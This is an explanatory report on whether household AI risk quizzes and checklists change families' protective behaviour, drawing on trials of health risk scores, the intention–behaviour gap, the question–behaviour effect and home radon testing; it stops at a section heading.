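# Do household AI risk assessments change protective behaviour?

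## What household AI risk assessments are and how their effect is judged

A household AI risk assessment is a quiz, checklist or score that a family uses to assess its exposure to AI risks. These include scammers who clone a relative's voice, chatbots that give children harmful advice, and leaks of private information typed into AI services. Publishers, companies and health educators offer these tools on the assumption, which few researchers have tested, that families who know their risks will protect themselves better.

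Parents have reason to want help. Common Sense Media's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) describes a US survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. In it, 36% of 9-year-olds had used an AI chatbot, and 73% of children had done so by 13, the official minimum age for the most popular services.

A household AI risk assessment is about a particular family. This report counts an outside body's verdict on how safe a product is as a product rating, which is the same for every family. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessments*, which score AI products against eight principles, are therefore product ratings despite their name. The two kinds of assessment can give different results. For example, a child's chatbot may have an excellent rating while the grandparents would still send money to a voice that sounded like their grandson.

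Household tools differ in what they give families. Future Minds Press' *AI For Parents Checklist* takes about five minutes of answering questions and produces a personalised list of steps to print, but no score. ClickAware's *Is Your Family a Cybersecurity Risk?*, a general security quiz, opens with alarming statistics (82% of breaches involve human error or manipulation) and ends with a "Cyber Awareness Score". Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation, has a family toolkit that starts with a questionnaire, and Stay Safe Online has a "Human vs AI" game in which players guess whether a voice is real.

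### One quiz in detail

"How AI-Smart Is Your Family?", a free quiz from the health-education group Generation Health, has 20 questions in five domains and takes about seven minutes. It assesses how ready a family is to use tools like ChatGPT safely and critically, especially for health questions. Fifteen of the questions are self-reports about the family, and the other five are real-world scenarios.

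After answering 20 questions about being careful with chatbots, the family gets "Your AI Literacy Report", with a score. The family can then ask a chat assistant for advice. The assistant runs on Anthropic's AI and has ready-made questions about what the score means, when to trust AI and tips for the family. Generation Health labels the quiz an educational awareness tool and disclaims any medical use.

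Generation Health bases its mix of question types on 2022 research by Yoon and colleagues. In that research, people's self-reports correlated with their actual digital health skills at only 0.53, while their answers to scenario questions correlated at 0.76 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). This is a good reason to use scenarios, though three quarters of the quiz still relies on self-reports. Both figures show how well questions measure a skill, not whether a family behaves differently after answering them. Generation Health's references cover chatbots' error rates, gaps in patients' health literacy and the role of family doctors, but include no trial of the quiz.

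### From a finished quiz to a safer home

A quiz protects a family only if its members believe the result, decide to act on it, do so, keep doing so, and are safer because of it. For example, relatives might privately agree on a safe word that a caller must give to prove who they are.

| Link in the chain | What a researcher can measure | Example: a family safe word |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the assessment | Share of families that finish | The parents reach the last question |
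| Believe the result | Knowledge, trust, sense of risk | They accept that a cloned voice could fool them |
| Decide | Intention | They tick "we will agree a safe word" |
| Act | Self-reported action or observed behaviour | They choose a word and tell the children |
| Keep acting | The same, months later | Everyone still remembers the word |
| Be safer | Harm | A fake call comes and nobody sends money |

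Protective behaviour is something a person does that lowers a risk, so it begins only at the "act" stage. Observed behaviour is what a system or a researcher records people doing, such as a changed setting in an account log. Self-reported action is what people tell a researcher they did.

Measures from the top of the table make a tool look better than measures from the bottom, partly because families drop out at every link. If, for illustration, 70% of families get through each link, a survey of those that finished the quiz will find that 49% have resolved to act (0.7 × 0.7). Of all the families that opened the quiz, about 12% will end up safer (0.7⁶). Both figures are correct, but a vendor would prefer to publish the higher one.

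Timing inflates the early measures too. A knowledge test straight after a lesson mostly measures short-term recall. People also like to give the right answer. Patients often say they have understood whether or not they have, according to a US government health literacy toolkit cited in Generation Health.

Researchers stop early mainly because the later links are expensive to follow. An intention question costs one more screen in a survey, while counting harm takes months and thousands of people, since most families will not meet a scammer in any given week. It can be done, though. GASA's *What Uganda’s IVR Trial Shows About Practice-Based Scam Prevention* describes a trial of fraud training by automated phone calls that 27,162 mobile-money users joined. Six to nine months later, trained users were 20% less likely than the control group to lose money to fraud. (GASA, an anti-scam alliance,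 also gives the result as 20% less money lost, which is a different quantity.)

Even less attention goes to how long protection lasts. Papatsaroucha, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2026), in *Human Vulnerability Assessment in Cybersecurity*, reviewed methods proposed between 2017 and 2025 for assessing people's weaknesses to cyber-attack. They found a fragmented field that often assesses vulnerability once and treats it as static, although it shifts with circumstances and experience.

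### What a trial can show

*Participants’ experiences of potential adverse effects of an intervention*, a study of a health-education programme in East Africa, defines an effect as an increase or decrease in an outcome that the intervention caused. Causation is difficult to establish because families who seek out an AI quiz are probably more careful than their neighbours to begin with. Simply comparing quiz-takers with everyone else would count their existing caution as an effect of the quiz.

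A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people at random either to the tool or to a control group, which goes without it or gets something else. The groups then differ on average only in whether they were given the tool. But merely asking people about a behaviour can change it (the question–behaviour effect), so a long survey about scams can act as a mild treatment for the control group.

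*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) is the randomised trial closest to a household AI assessment. The 592 participants analysed were Australian adults who had used ChatGPT in the past six months and had no university education. One group watched an animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, another looked at images that covered the same points, and the control group saw neither. Everyone then rated how willing they were to ask ChatGPT about various things, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try"). For riskier questions, such as whether a symptom calls for a doctor, the control group averaged 3.12, the images group 2.69 and the animation group 2.42. The three groups hardly differed on safer requests, such as explaining a health condition, so the animation and images had made people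 more selective about what they would ask.

An average from a few hundred people is an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how precise it is. The animation group's average of 2.42 has a 95% confidence interval of 2.27 to 2.56. If the researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated the interval the same way each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true average. The control group's interval, 2.98 to 3.27, is well above the animation group's, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

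To compare trials that use different scales, researchers calculate an effect size, d, by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. In the Australian trial, the averages of the animation and control groups differed by 0.70 points and the standard deviation was about 1 in both groups, so d is about 0.7. For the images, d is about 0.4. By the usual convention, which Conner and Norman (2025) also follow in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.7 means that the average person in the animation group was more cautious than about three quarters of the control group.

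That is an impressive result for a short film, but it concerns intentions, which are three steps short of a safer home. Ayre and colleagues warn that changed intentions may not lead to changed behaviour. Their participants also had to spend a set time with the material, which parents at home do not have to do.

As of December 2026, no published controlled trial appears to have given families an AI risk assessment and then measured what they did. Most research on families and AI is at an earlier stage. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026) catalogues several family studies that record parents' concerns, their acceptance of AI or their intentions, and the review *Family-school autonomy support for children's responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* calls the evidence from families thin and largely descriptive.

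Trials of other short lessons about AI come somewhat closer to measuring protection. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk about politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. A brief warning that chatbots can have such instructions, and may present facts selectively, cut the shift in people's beliefs by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). This is a kind of protection, but the trial measured beliefs at the end of one conversation, when the warning was still fresh.

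*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) recorded what pupils did. In a French middle school, 76 pupils took a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail, and two days later they and 40 others solved science problems with a chatbot's help. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem and made half of the prompts deliberately vague. Workshop pupils accepted the vague prompts 51.5% of the time, against 66.7% for the others, and when they accepted one they were twice as likely to ask a follow-up question (59.2% against 27.9%, d = 0.80). However, whole classes were assigned to one group or the other according to the timetable, and 27 workshop pupils missed the test, so some of the gap may come from differences between the pupils tested.

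A side result may matter more to quiz designers. The pupils also filled in questionnaires about their attitudes to AI and their own thinking habits, but their scores did not robustly predict what they then did. The AI questionnaire had not been formally validated for their age group, so this is weak evidence against self-reports in general. It is still a reason for caution about a tool that consists mostly of self-reports.

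*ConGISATA* (2026), a study of workplace-style security training, tracked users' everyday security behaviour and kept showing them up-to-date details of it. Behaviour scores rose in that group but not in the comparison group. The assessment was continuous and based on what users did, whereas a family quiz is taken in one sitting and relies on the family's own account.

None of this is a test of a household AI assessment. Evidence on whether people act on a result and keep acting has to come from fields such as health and home safety.

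### Protection motivation theory

Borrowing from health and cybersecurity research only makes sense if people respond to a chatbot risk score roughly as they respond to feedback about their lungs or passwords. Protection motivation theory gives some reason to think they do, since researchers apply it in both fields.

R. W. Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975, in *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change*. A fear appeal is a message that describes a harm in order to move people to a recommended action. Rogers held that three components of the message matter: how bad the harm is, how probable it is, and how well the recommended response works. Each prompts a corresponding judgement in the reader, and these judgements shape the change in attitude. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, revised the theory to add people's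 belief that they can carry out the response. To test the revision, they gave 153 undergraduate smokers bogus essays that varied the probability and seriousness of smoking-related disease, the benefit of quitting, and the reader's ability to control the habit.

In the form that Bada and Nurse (2019), in *The Social and Psychological Impact of Cyber-Attacks*, apply to online threats, people make two appraisals:

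- Threat appraisal is a person's judgement of how serious and how likely the harm is, set against the rewards of carrying on as before.
- Coping appraisal is a person's judgement of whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can do it (self-efficacy), set against what it costs them in money, time or bother.

Researchers disagree about how severity, probability and efficacy combine to produce motivation. In the original version of the theory, according to UNC School of Medicine's *Protection Motivation Theory*, they multiply. Older theories of motivation also multiply their factors, and Newcastle University's *Protection Motivation Theory* notes that motivation is then zero if any factor is zero. Suppose a parent rates the severity of a voice-clone scam at 9 out of 10, its probability at 8 and the usefulness of a safe word at 0. Multiplying the ratings gives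 zero motivation. Adding them gives 17 out of 30, so the parent may do something despite doubting that it will work.

Rogers (1985), in *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals*, tested his own earlier multiplying rule. He described a hypothetical danger to 89 undergraduates, varied the three components, and asked about their intentions. Their answers fitted an additive rule well but did not fit the multiplying one. This counts against the multiplying rule, although students' responses to a hypothetical danger cannot settle how a worried family behaves.

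Under either rule, a score alone can affect a family's threat appraisal, since a poor result shows that the family is vulnerable. Its coping appraisal changes only if it also gets a step that it believes will work and can manage. Bada and Nurse suspect that the public already sees cyber-attacks as a serious threat, but lacks confidence in its own ability and in the remedies, which also seem like a lot of trouble. If the same is true of AI risks, an opening page full of breach statistics reinforces a sense of threat that families already have.

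### The intention–behaviour gap

Bada and Nurse note that researchers who use the theory most often measure protection motivation by asking people what they intend to do. The difference between what people say they will do and what they do is called the intention–behaviour gap. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), by Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran, gives the best-known estimate of it. The paper pooled 47 randomised experiments in which a treatment had strengthened people's intentions and their behaviour was then followed up. On average, the treatments changed intentions by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36. Assuming normal distributions, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group and did more of the intended behaviour than about 64% of the control group, where 50% would mean no effect.

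Later, narrower reviews collected by Conner and Norman differ on how much smaller the change in behaviour is than the change in intention. Across 11 experiments on exercise, intention changed by 0.45 and behaviour by only 0.15. Across 25 on exercise or diet, the figures were 0.64 and 0.41. In the 2006 analysis, effects on behaviour were also smaller when researchers followed people for longer than about eleven and a half weeks.

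These averages overstate the effect of a typical tool, because the reviewers included only experiments that had shifted intentions, and many quizzes will not. Some treatments, however, change behaviour by another route. Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 experiments that had failed to shift intentions (d = 0.07) and still found a small effect on behaviour (d = 0.20). Self-report does not always inflate results either, since effects on behaviour in the 47 experiments were typically larger when researchers measured it objectively than when participants reported it themselves.

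Most of the gap between intention and behaviour comes from people who intend to act and don't. Sheeran put them at about 47% of those who intend to act, and *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of vaccination in Hong Kong, repeats that figure. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) discusses the reasons. People forget, sometimes within seconds. In one experiment, 8% of healthy young participants forgot an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24% did when their attention was divided. People also miss brief or rare opportunities to act, and skip the preparation that the action depends on.

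All of these can affect a family safe word. Relatives have to agree on it beforehand, and may need it only once, years later, during a frightening phone call. A privacy setting should be less affected, since a parent only has to change it once. Checking a chatbot's health advice every time is harder still, because Webb and Sheeran found that intentions affect behaviour less when it is habitual.

Some researchers defend trials that measure only intentions. In a debate about climate messages, Dablander and colleagues argued that intervention studies must measure behaviour, and Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reply to Dablander et al* that changing behaviour is a key goal but not the only valid one. That seems fair for research that screens many messages cheaply to find a few worth a proper trial, but it is a poor reason for judging by intentions alone a product that promises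 to make a family safer.

### False reassurance

A tool that doesn't change a family's behaviour wastes seven minutes, but one that persuades an exposed family that it is safe may do more harm. False reassurance, the form of complacency that matters most here, means feeling safer than one is because of a good score, a completed checklist or an installed control. Doctors know the problem from medical testing. AJGP's *June 2026 Clinical challenge* (2026), a quiz for Australian general practitioners, includes the answer option that patients with a reassuring test result may put less effort into healthy living.

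A quiz's score bands could falsely reassure a family. A household cybersecurity checkup from SANS (2025), a security-training organisation, has eight questions, and it gives families with 12 to 16 points the title "Cyber Star" and praises their excellent choices. If each question carries two points, as a maximum of 16 implies, a family can earn the title while scoring zero on two questions, and a scammer might exploit one of those two weaknesses. In protection motivation theory, the title could lower the family's threat appraisal, and with it their motive to do more.

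Some families are right to feel reassured by a good score because they are well protected. Reassurance is false only when a family feels safer than it is, so a researcher has to measure both the family's sense of safety and its actual exposure. An average result can also hide the problem. If half the families in a trial score badly and become 20 percentage points more likely to act, while the other half score well and become 10 points less likely, the average effect is a gain of 5 points, even though half the families are worse off for having taken part. To detect this, a researcher would have to compare the high scorers with control families who answered the same questions equally well but never saw a score.

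## Health questionnaires and disease-risk scores

Health services have given people personal risk scores for decades, partly on the assumption, shared by household AI risk assessments, that people who learn of a risk will act to reduce it. Medicine therefore has the largest body of trials on whether a personal result changes what people do. Most of these trials concern smoking, diet, exercise and cancer screening. Giving up cigarettes is much harder than agreeing a safe word, but the sequence of questions, score and advice is nearly the same in both kinds of assessment.

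### How a risk score works

A doctor, nurse or website collects facts about a person, and a formula turns them into a probability of disease. The Gail model, the first such formula for breast cancer, uses a woman's age, her age at her first period and first live birth, how many breast biopsies she has had, how many showed abnormal cells, and how many close relatives have had the disease. *Effect of interventions incorporating personalised cancer risk information on intentions and behaviour* (Usher-Smith, Silarova and colleagues, 2018) reviewed eight trials of personal breast cancer risk, all of which used this model. The Harvard Cancer Risk tool, which several bowel cancer trials used, also covers habits such as drinking, exercise and eating red meat.

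To build a formula like this, researchers compare people who developed the disease with people who did not, and estimate how much each factor raises the risk. Suppose 2% of women of a certain age develop a disease within ten years, one factor multiplies the risk by 1.5 and another doubles it. A woman with both factors then has a ten-year risk of about 6%. (The numbers are invented, and real models are more elaborate.)

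She might receive that 6% as a percentage, as a bar beside the average woman's bar, or as a picture of 100 small figures with six coloured in. Or she might get only a label, such as "moderate". A percentage gives her absolute risk, and a statement that she is above average gives her comparative risk. The same risk can seem low when given as 6% and high when given as three times the average.

Clinics use disease-risk scores to decide whom to offer treatment, such as statins for people with more than a 10% chance of cardiovascular disease within ten years. Scores can work well for this even if no patient changes their habits. Clinics also hope that a high score will motivate people to live more healthily. A household AI quiz can only motivate people, because they have to take any protective steps themselves, such as agreeing on a safe word.

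### What changes after people learn their risk

The broadest evidence comes from *Can Communicating Personalised Disease Risk Promote Healthy Behaviour Change?* (French, Cameron and colleagues, 2017), a review of nine systematic reviews. The nine reviews covered 36 separate studies that compared smoking, diet, physical activity and drinking between people who received a personal estimate of disease risk and people who did not. None of the reviews concluded that the effects on behaviour were strong or consistent, and any changes were short-lived. French and colleagues could not pool the results because 11 of the studies appeared in more than one review.

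Two of the nine reviews dealt with numerical risk estimates, the kind of feedback closest to a quiz score, and French and colleagues found these particularly unpromising. The more recent review covered three randomised trials. None found a significant effect on smoking, or on diet, exercise or drinking where these were measured. Blood pressure and cholesterol fell slightly, possibly because doctors also received the scores and could prescribe drugs. In that case, the scores would have guided treatment rather than motivated patients to change their behaviour.

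The way test results are presented may affect whether smokers quit. When smokers had spirometry, a test of how well the lungs work, and got their results in the usual form, the pooled effect on quitting was small and uncertain (relative risk 1.18, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.81, where 1 means no effect). When they also learned their "lung age", roughly the age at which their lung function would be normal, they were about twice as likely to quit as the comparison group (2.12, 1.24 to 3.62). This result is promising but comes from a handful of trials.

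Early gains can also fade. In one of the reviews, smokers who learned the result of a genetic test were more likely than others to have quit two to six months later (relative risk 1.55, 1.09 to 2.21). At the last follow-up the difference had gone (1.03, 0.64 to 1.65), so results from the first few months can overstate the lasting effect.

Hollands, French and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, reviewed 18 trials that told people their genetic risk of disease. The results had no significant effect on any of seven behaviours, including quitting smoking, physical activity and going to screening, though the result for diet was on the borderline of a small benefit. The few trials that measured motivation, depression or anxiety found no effect on those either. These findings mostly support people who had expected genetic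 results to change very little. Others had expected genetic results to motivate people more than other results because they are so personal, or to make people fatalistic because a disease "in the genes" seems beyond control.

Only four of the 18 trials had a low risk of bias, and most relied on participants' own reports. In ten trials, the groups differed in more than the genetic information. In one trial of smokers, for example, 11% of the genetic-feedback group had quit at follow-up, against 5% of the control group, but the feedback group had also received four sessions of telephone counselling. The intervals are also wide. For smoking, the pooled odds ratio was 0.92, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.35, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. The evidence is against an effect large enough to justify testing people's DNA to motivate them.

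Usher-Smith and colleagues' review of personal cancer risk covers 19 randomised trials, 12 of which recorded whether people went for screening. People who received a personal risk estimate were no more likely to attend than people who did not (pooled relative risk 1.00, 0.97 to 1.03). The body of the paper gives 1.02, which makes no practical difference. Only one of the 12 trials found a significant effect, and its participants also received telephone counselling and an offer of group or genetic counselling.

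Attitudes and intentions changed somewhat more often. In a trial, Lipkus and Klein gave 160 members of the public written information about bowel cancer, and gave some of them details of their own risk factors as well. The control group's average intention to complete a home test was 2.21 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.65 among people who got details of their own risk factors and about 6.5 among those who also learned how their number of risk factors compared with the average. Despite this large increase in intention, Usher-Smith and colleagues count the trial among those with no effect on screening. Most trials that measured intention found no change in it. In one, hundreds of patients used an interactive computer programme about bowel screening, which included a personal risk assessment for only some of them. Both groups averaged 4.3 out of 5 when asked how sure they were that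 they would book a test.

Some behaviours did respond. In two trials, people who received skin cancer risk feedback along with other materials protected themselves from the sun a little more. A lung cancer trial compared a leaflet alone with the same leaflet plus a personal risk estimate. Current smokers who got the estimate were no more likely to quit, but recent quitters who got it had nearly twice the odds of still not smoking six months later (odds ratio 1.91, 1.03 to 3.55). The interval only just excludes 1, and participants reported their own smoking status, so the finding needs repeating. If it holds, a risk score is better at helping people keep up a change than at getting them to start one.

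Two trials of breast self-examination show how much the parts of a programme beyond the risk assessment can contribute. In one, women attended four weekly two-hour sessions with a health counsellor, and the share who reported examining their breasts rose from 35% to 52%, compared with a rise from 33% to 36% in the control group. In the other, women received printed sheets with their risk and advice on barriers to mammography. At follow-up, 57% of them examined their breasts, compared with 58% of women who had received general information.

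A plausible reason for these weak results, according to French and colleagues, is that the programmes rarely addressed people's coping appraisal. Of the 36 studies, 33 gave participants information about the possible consequences of their behaviour. Only three had the stated aim of strengthening self-efficacy, one had the stated aim of strengthening response efficacy, and one prompted people to monitor their own behaviour. In a broader set of experiments that French and colleagues cite, raising people's sense of risk changed their later behaviour by an average of d = 0.23. Where the experiments also raised response efficacy and self-efficacy, the average was 0.45. These experiments were not mainly about personal scores, so they do not prove that a score with better advice would be twice as effective, but they suggest that such advice is worth testing.

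The comparison with AI quizzes is weakened because French and colleagues left out risk estimates based purely on people's current habits, which are what a family AI quiz mostly covers. A genetic test gives people information they could not have worked out themselves, whereas a family that ticks "we have no safe word" already knew that. But every weak answer in a quiz is about something the family can change, unlike a gene.

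### Seeing one's own scan

The most encouraging results come from showing patients images of their own bodies. Some clinics show patients ultrasound or CT images of their arteries, ultraviolet photographs of sun damage to their skin, or photographs of plaque on their teeth, and explain what the images mean. Across 21 randomised trials with 9,248 participants, this feedback improved several behaviours, most often measured after 12 months. The table compares these results with those for DNA and cancer risk. An odds ratio or relative risk of 1 means no effect, as does a d of 0.

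| What people received | Behaviour | Trials | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-based risk (Hollands and colleagues) | Quitting smoking | 6 | Odds ratio 0.92 (0.63 to 1.35) |
| DNA-based risk | Healthier diet | 7 | d = 0.12 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| DNA-based risk | Physical activity | 6 | d = −0.03 (−0.13 to 0.08) |
| Personal cancer risk (Usher-Smith and colleagues) | Attending screening | 12 | Relative risk 1.00 (0.97 to 1.03) |
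| Images of their own body | Not smoking | 8 | Relative risk 1.11 (1.01 to 1.23) |
| Images of their own body | Healthier diet | 5 | d = 0.30 (0.11 to 0.50) |
| Images of their own body | Physical activity | 4 | d = 0.11 (0.00 to 0.21) |
| Images of their own body | Taking medication | 6 | d = 0.04 (−0.24 to 0.32) |

These effects are small. If 20% of the control group were not smoking, a relative risk of 1.11 would mean that about 22% of the group that saw images were not smoking. There were concerns about bias in all 21 trials, and nearly all relied on self-reported behaviour. Systolic blood pressure, which participants cannot misreport, also fell slightly (by 1.58 mm Hg, 0.74 to 2.41), and this makes the behavioural results more believable.

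A picture might change behaviour more than a number because it is harder to dismiss as applying to somebody else. A scan shows people damage they already have, whereas a score gives the proportion of people who may develop a disease. People also find it hard to judge whether a 6% risk is high, but they can see that a narrowed artery is bad without any explanation. Psychologists think that concrete images trigger emotional associations more readily than abstract statements do.

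The trials do not show whether the picture itself caused the effect. Many participants already had a serious condition or a known risk factor such as smoking, and might have responded to any bad news from a doctor. In some trials the control group had no scan, so the effect could have come from the appointment and the attention. Only some trials used the cleanest test, which is to scan everyone and show the image to only half.

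For AI risks, the equivalent of a scan would be a demonstration on the family itself, such as a convincing clone of a parent's voice. It is uncertain whether this would have the same effect, because a scan shows harm that has already begun, while a voice clone shows only that an attack is possible.

### Workplace assessments with and without a programme

Employers have long offered health questionnaires to staff, and reviews for the Community Guide, a US collection of public health recommendations, treat these as a separate subject. The Task Force on Community Preventive Services' *Assessment of Health Risks with Feedback to Change Employees’ Health* (2006) defines the assessment as collecting information on at least two of an employee's health behaviours or indicators, turning it into a score or category of risk, and giving the employee the result. A household AI risk assessment follows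 the same steps with AI habits in place of health habits.

The Community Preventive Services Task Force's *Worksite* review covers 32 studies of feedback used alone, finds small and inconsistent effects, and concludes that the evidence is insufficient. It also covers 51 studies of feedback combined with health education, and recommends the combination on strong evidence. In the median result for the combination, smoking became 13.3% less common in relative terms, the share of people who did not always wear a seat belt fell by 27.6%, and systolic blood pressure fell by 2.6 mm Hg. People ate only 0.09 more servings of fruit and vegetables a day, or roughly one extra serving every 11 days.

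"Insufficient evidence" means that the panel could not tell whether feedback alone works, mainly because so few of the studies had a proper comparison. Only eight of the 32 compared employees who got the assessment with others who got less or nothing. Another 23 measured the same employees before and after, so any change may have had other causes, such as a new state seat-belt law.

Drop-out exaggerates the improvement reported in the before-and-after studies. Most of them analysed only employees who came back for the follow-up, and few came back. Suppose 1,000 employees complete an assessment and 100 of them improve their habits. If 60% of the improvers return for the follow-up, but only 20% of the rest do, the researchers will see 60 improvers among 240 people. They will report that 25% improved when the true figure is 10%. Self-reports can inflate the figure further.

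The positive verdict on the combined programmes leaves open whether the risk score adds anything to the education. Almost all of the programmes included health education that lasted more than an hour or took place more than once, and about a third offered incentives or a competition. In seven studies, the programmes cost between $65 and $285 per participant per year, in 2005 dollars. Many trials gave the control group the assessment alone, so they could show only what education adds to a score. Measuring the score's own effect would require a group that received the education without the assessment, and the Community Preventive Services Task Force lists that effect as an open question.

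A free quiz that a family takes once resembles the version for which the panel found insufficient evidence. The panel also warns that people who think or know they have serious health risks may be the least likely to take part. If families behave the same way, an AI quiz will mostly reach those that need it least.

### When the questions themselves change behaviour

A quiz might help even if nobody cares about the score, because asking people about a behaviour can make them more likely to do it (the question–behaviour effect). In the original experiment (Sherman, 1980), 31% of people who had predicted whether they would do something socially desirable later reported doing it, compared with 4% of those who had made no prediction. If the effect were usually this large, any questionnaire about AI safety would be worth sending out.

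Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016), in *The question-behaviour effect*, pooled 94 tests with 116,087 participants and found that answering questions about a behaviour increased it by an average of g = 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.18), where g is a version of d corrected for small samples. That is probably too high, because small studies with large effects were over-represented, a typical sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. Adding an estimated 20 missing studies reduced the effect to 0.08 (0.04 to 0.12). The effect was 0.07 (0.04 to 0.10) in the 27 tests with a low risk of bias and 0.20 in the others. An effect of 0.07 means that the average person who answered questions did more of the behaviour than about 53% of those who did not.

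Wood, Conner and Miles (2016), in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, found a larger average effect, d = 0.24, across 116 published tests, and saw promise in questions as a low-cost public health measure. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) disagreed in a commentary, *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*. Their own review, limited to randomised trials of health behaviour, had found d = 0.09. Part of the difference came from how each team categorised behaviours, but Wood and colleagues had also included non-randomised studies and had made no standard assessment of bias. Rodrigues and colleagues also pointed to two large trials, on bowel cancer screening and organ donation, that found no effect. Rodrigues and colleagues have the stronger case, because the better-controlled studies in the analysis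 by Wilding and colleagues give almost the same small figure.

The effect varied widely between behaviours. It was 0.61 for flossing (from only three tests), 0.41 for going to a health assessment and 0.22 for physical activity, but close to zero for health screening (0.01) and voting (0.06). In 12 tests, questions about drinking had no significant effect (−0.05, −0.11 to 0.01). In general, questions nudged people towards healthy behaviours (0.17) but did not get them to avoid unhealthy ones (−0.07). If AI habits follow this pattern, a question about agreeing a safe word is more likely to work than one about not typing private details into a chatbot.

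Most household quizzes ask people about their behaviour, which had a smaller average effect (0.07) than asking them to predict what they would do (0.25). The effect was also larger in laboratories (0.33) than in online studies (0.05, −0.01 to 0.11). These comparisons are between different studies, so the type of question may not be the cause. Still, families who answer questions at home about what they already do are in the conditions where the effect was smallest.

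Asking people about a behaviour can occasionally make them less likely to do it. One explanation of how questions affect behaviour is that they bring a person's existing attitude to mind, and the person then acts on it. Some studies have found that people with a negative attitude to a behaviour did less of it after answering questions about it. A parent who thinks safe words are silly, for example, might be less likely to choose one after a quiz mentions them. Wood and colleagues found little support for this explanation or for its main rivals, so nobody can yet predict reliably who will respond in which way.

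### Do people who get a low-risk result become careless?

Many people overestimate their risk of cancer, so an accurate score will often be lower than they feared. If reassuring results made people careless, routine risk scores could do widespread harm. The trials partly test whether reassurance has this effect.

Most of the evidence is against the idea that good news about risk makes people careless. Hollands and colleagues compared people who learned they carried a risky gene variant with people who learned they did not. If good news made people careless, the second group should have behaved worse. For smoking, the odds of quitting were slightly higher among carriers, but the difference could easily be chance (odds ratio 1.26, 0.81 to 1.97). Five of the six comparisons of this kind showed no clear difference. In the bowel cancer trial by Lipkus and Klein, people who learned they had fewer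 risk factors than average intended to take the test almost as strongly as people who learned they had more (6.43 against 6.65 out of 7), and both groups' intentions were far stronger than the control group's. Usher-Smith and colleagues found no evidence in their 19 trials that personal cancer risk information led to unhealthy behaviour by falsely reassuring people.

The exception among the six genetic comparisons is a trial with 162 relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease. Participants who learned that they carried a risk variant were more likely than non-carriers to report a change in the medicines or vitamins they took (odds ratio 2.61, 1.09 to 6.23). The difference could equally reflect complacency among non-carriers or extra effort among carriers. Such a change was reported by 28% of participants who got genetic results and 24% of those who did not, so there is no sign that getting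 results reduced these changes overall.

Low risk results lead some people to plan less screening. In a trial with 2,918 women aged 35 to 49, those with a ten-year breast cancer risk below 1.5% became more likely to plan to wait until 50 for a mammogram. Women with a higher risk did not significantly change their plans. In another trial, women attending a cervical smear test had ten minutes of counselling about their personal risk, which was low or very low for all of them. They had about half the odds of wanting their next test within a year (odds ratio 0.51, 0.41 to 0.64). Usher-Smith and colleagues count both as positive results. It is sensible for a woman to use her score to skip a test that would do her little good.

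Imaging trials provide similar, tentative evidence. Three trials tested whether the response depended on the scan result, and in all three, people with more advanced disease improved more than people with less. Those with clean scans therefore gained less, but this does not show that they ended up worse off than people who saw no scan.

These studies do not rule out false reassurance. None of the 19 cancer trials measured diet, exercise or drinking, habits that might worsen after a reassuring result, and only one measured smoking. Hollands and colleagues compared carriers with non-carriers, rather than comparing people who received a low result with similar people who did not receive one. Many trials also report only averages, which can hide a decline in protective behaviour among low scorers.

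A reassuring result from an AI quiz is also more likely to be wrong than one from a disease-risk model. The women who decided to postpone a mammogram got their estimates from a model of who develops breast cancer. No comparable data connect a family's quiz score with its chance of losing money to a cloned voice, so a good score may only mean that the quiz didn't cover the family's weak spot.

In one bowel cancer trial, a computer programme rated each patient's risk on a scale from very much below to very much above average. It strongly recommended screening to all of them, so a low score did not imply that a patient could skip the test. Adding the risk assessment did not increase screening among the 825 patients. An AI quiz could similarly recommend a safe word to every family, since families need one whatever their score.

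## Home radon tests and child-injury checks

Most disease-risk scores aim to change habits such as smoking, which may be one reason they achieve so little. Acting on a radon test is much easier. Radon is a radioactive gas that comes from traces of uranium in the soil and collects in houses, and only smoking causes more lung cancer. To test for it, a homeowner leaves a small detector indoors for a few days or months and posts it to a laboratory. If the level is high, a contractor can usually lower it with a pipe and a fan that draw the gas out from under the floor.

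Radon resembles AI risks. A family cannot see or smell the gas, and may not recognise a cloned voice. Radon has no culprit to be angry with, and it is almost as hard to be angry with a scammer who has not called yet. People also tend to think that the danger applies to others. Ireland's environment agency, EPA (2021), reported that two out of three people were unlikely to test because they believed their homes were unaffected.

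A radon test is a better instrument than an AI quiz because it measures the house itself rather than relying on what the family says. Researchers can also relate the result to health. Each extra 100 becquerels per cubic metre (Bq/m³, the unit of radon concentration) raises a person's lifetime risk of lung cancer by about 16% in relative terms, according to *Social factors and behavioural reactions to radon test outcomes underlie differences* (Irvine, Simms and colleagues, 2022). Radon is therefore close to a best case for household assessments, because the test is cheap and accurate and the danger has a known remedy.

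### The precaution adoption process model

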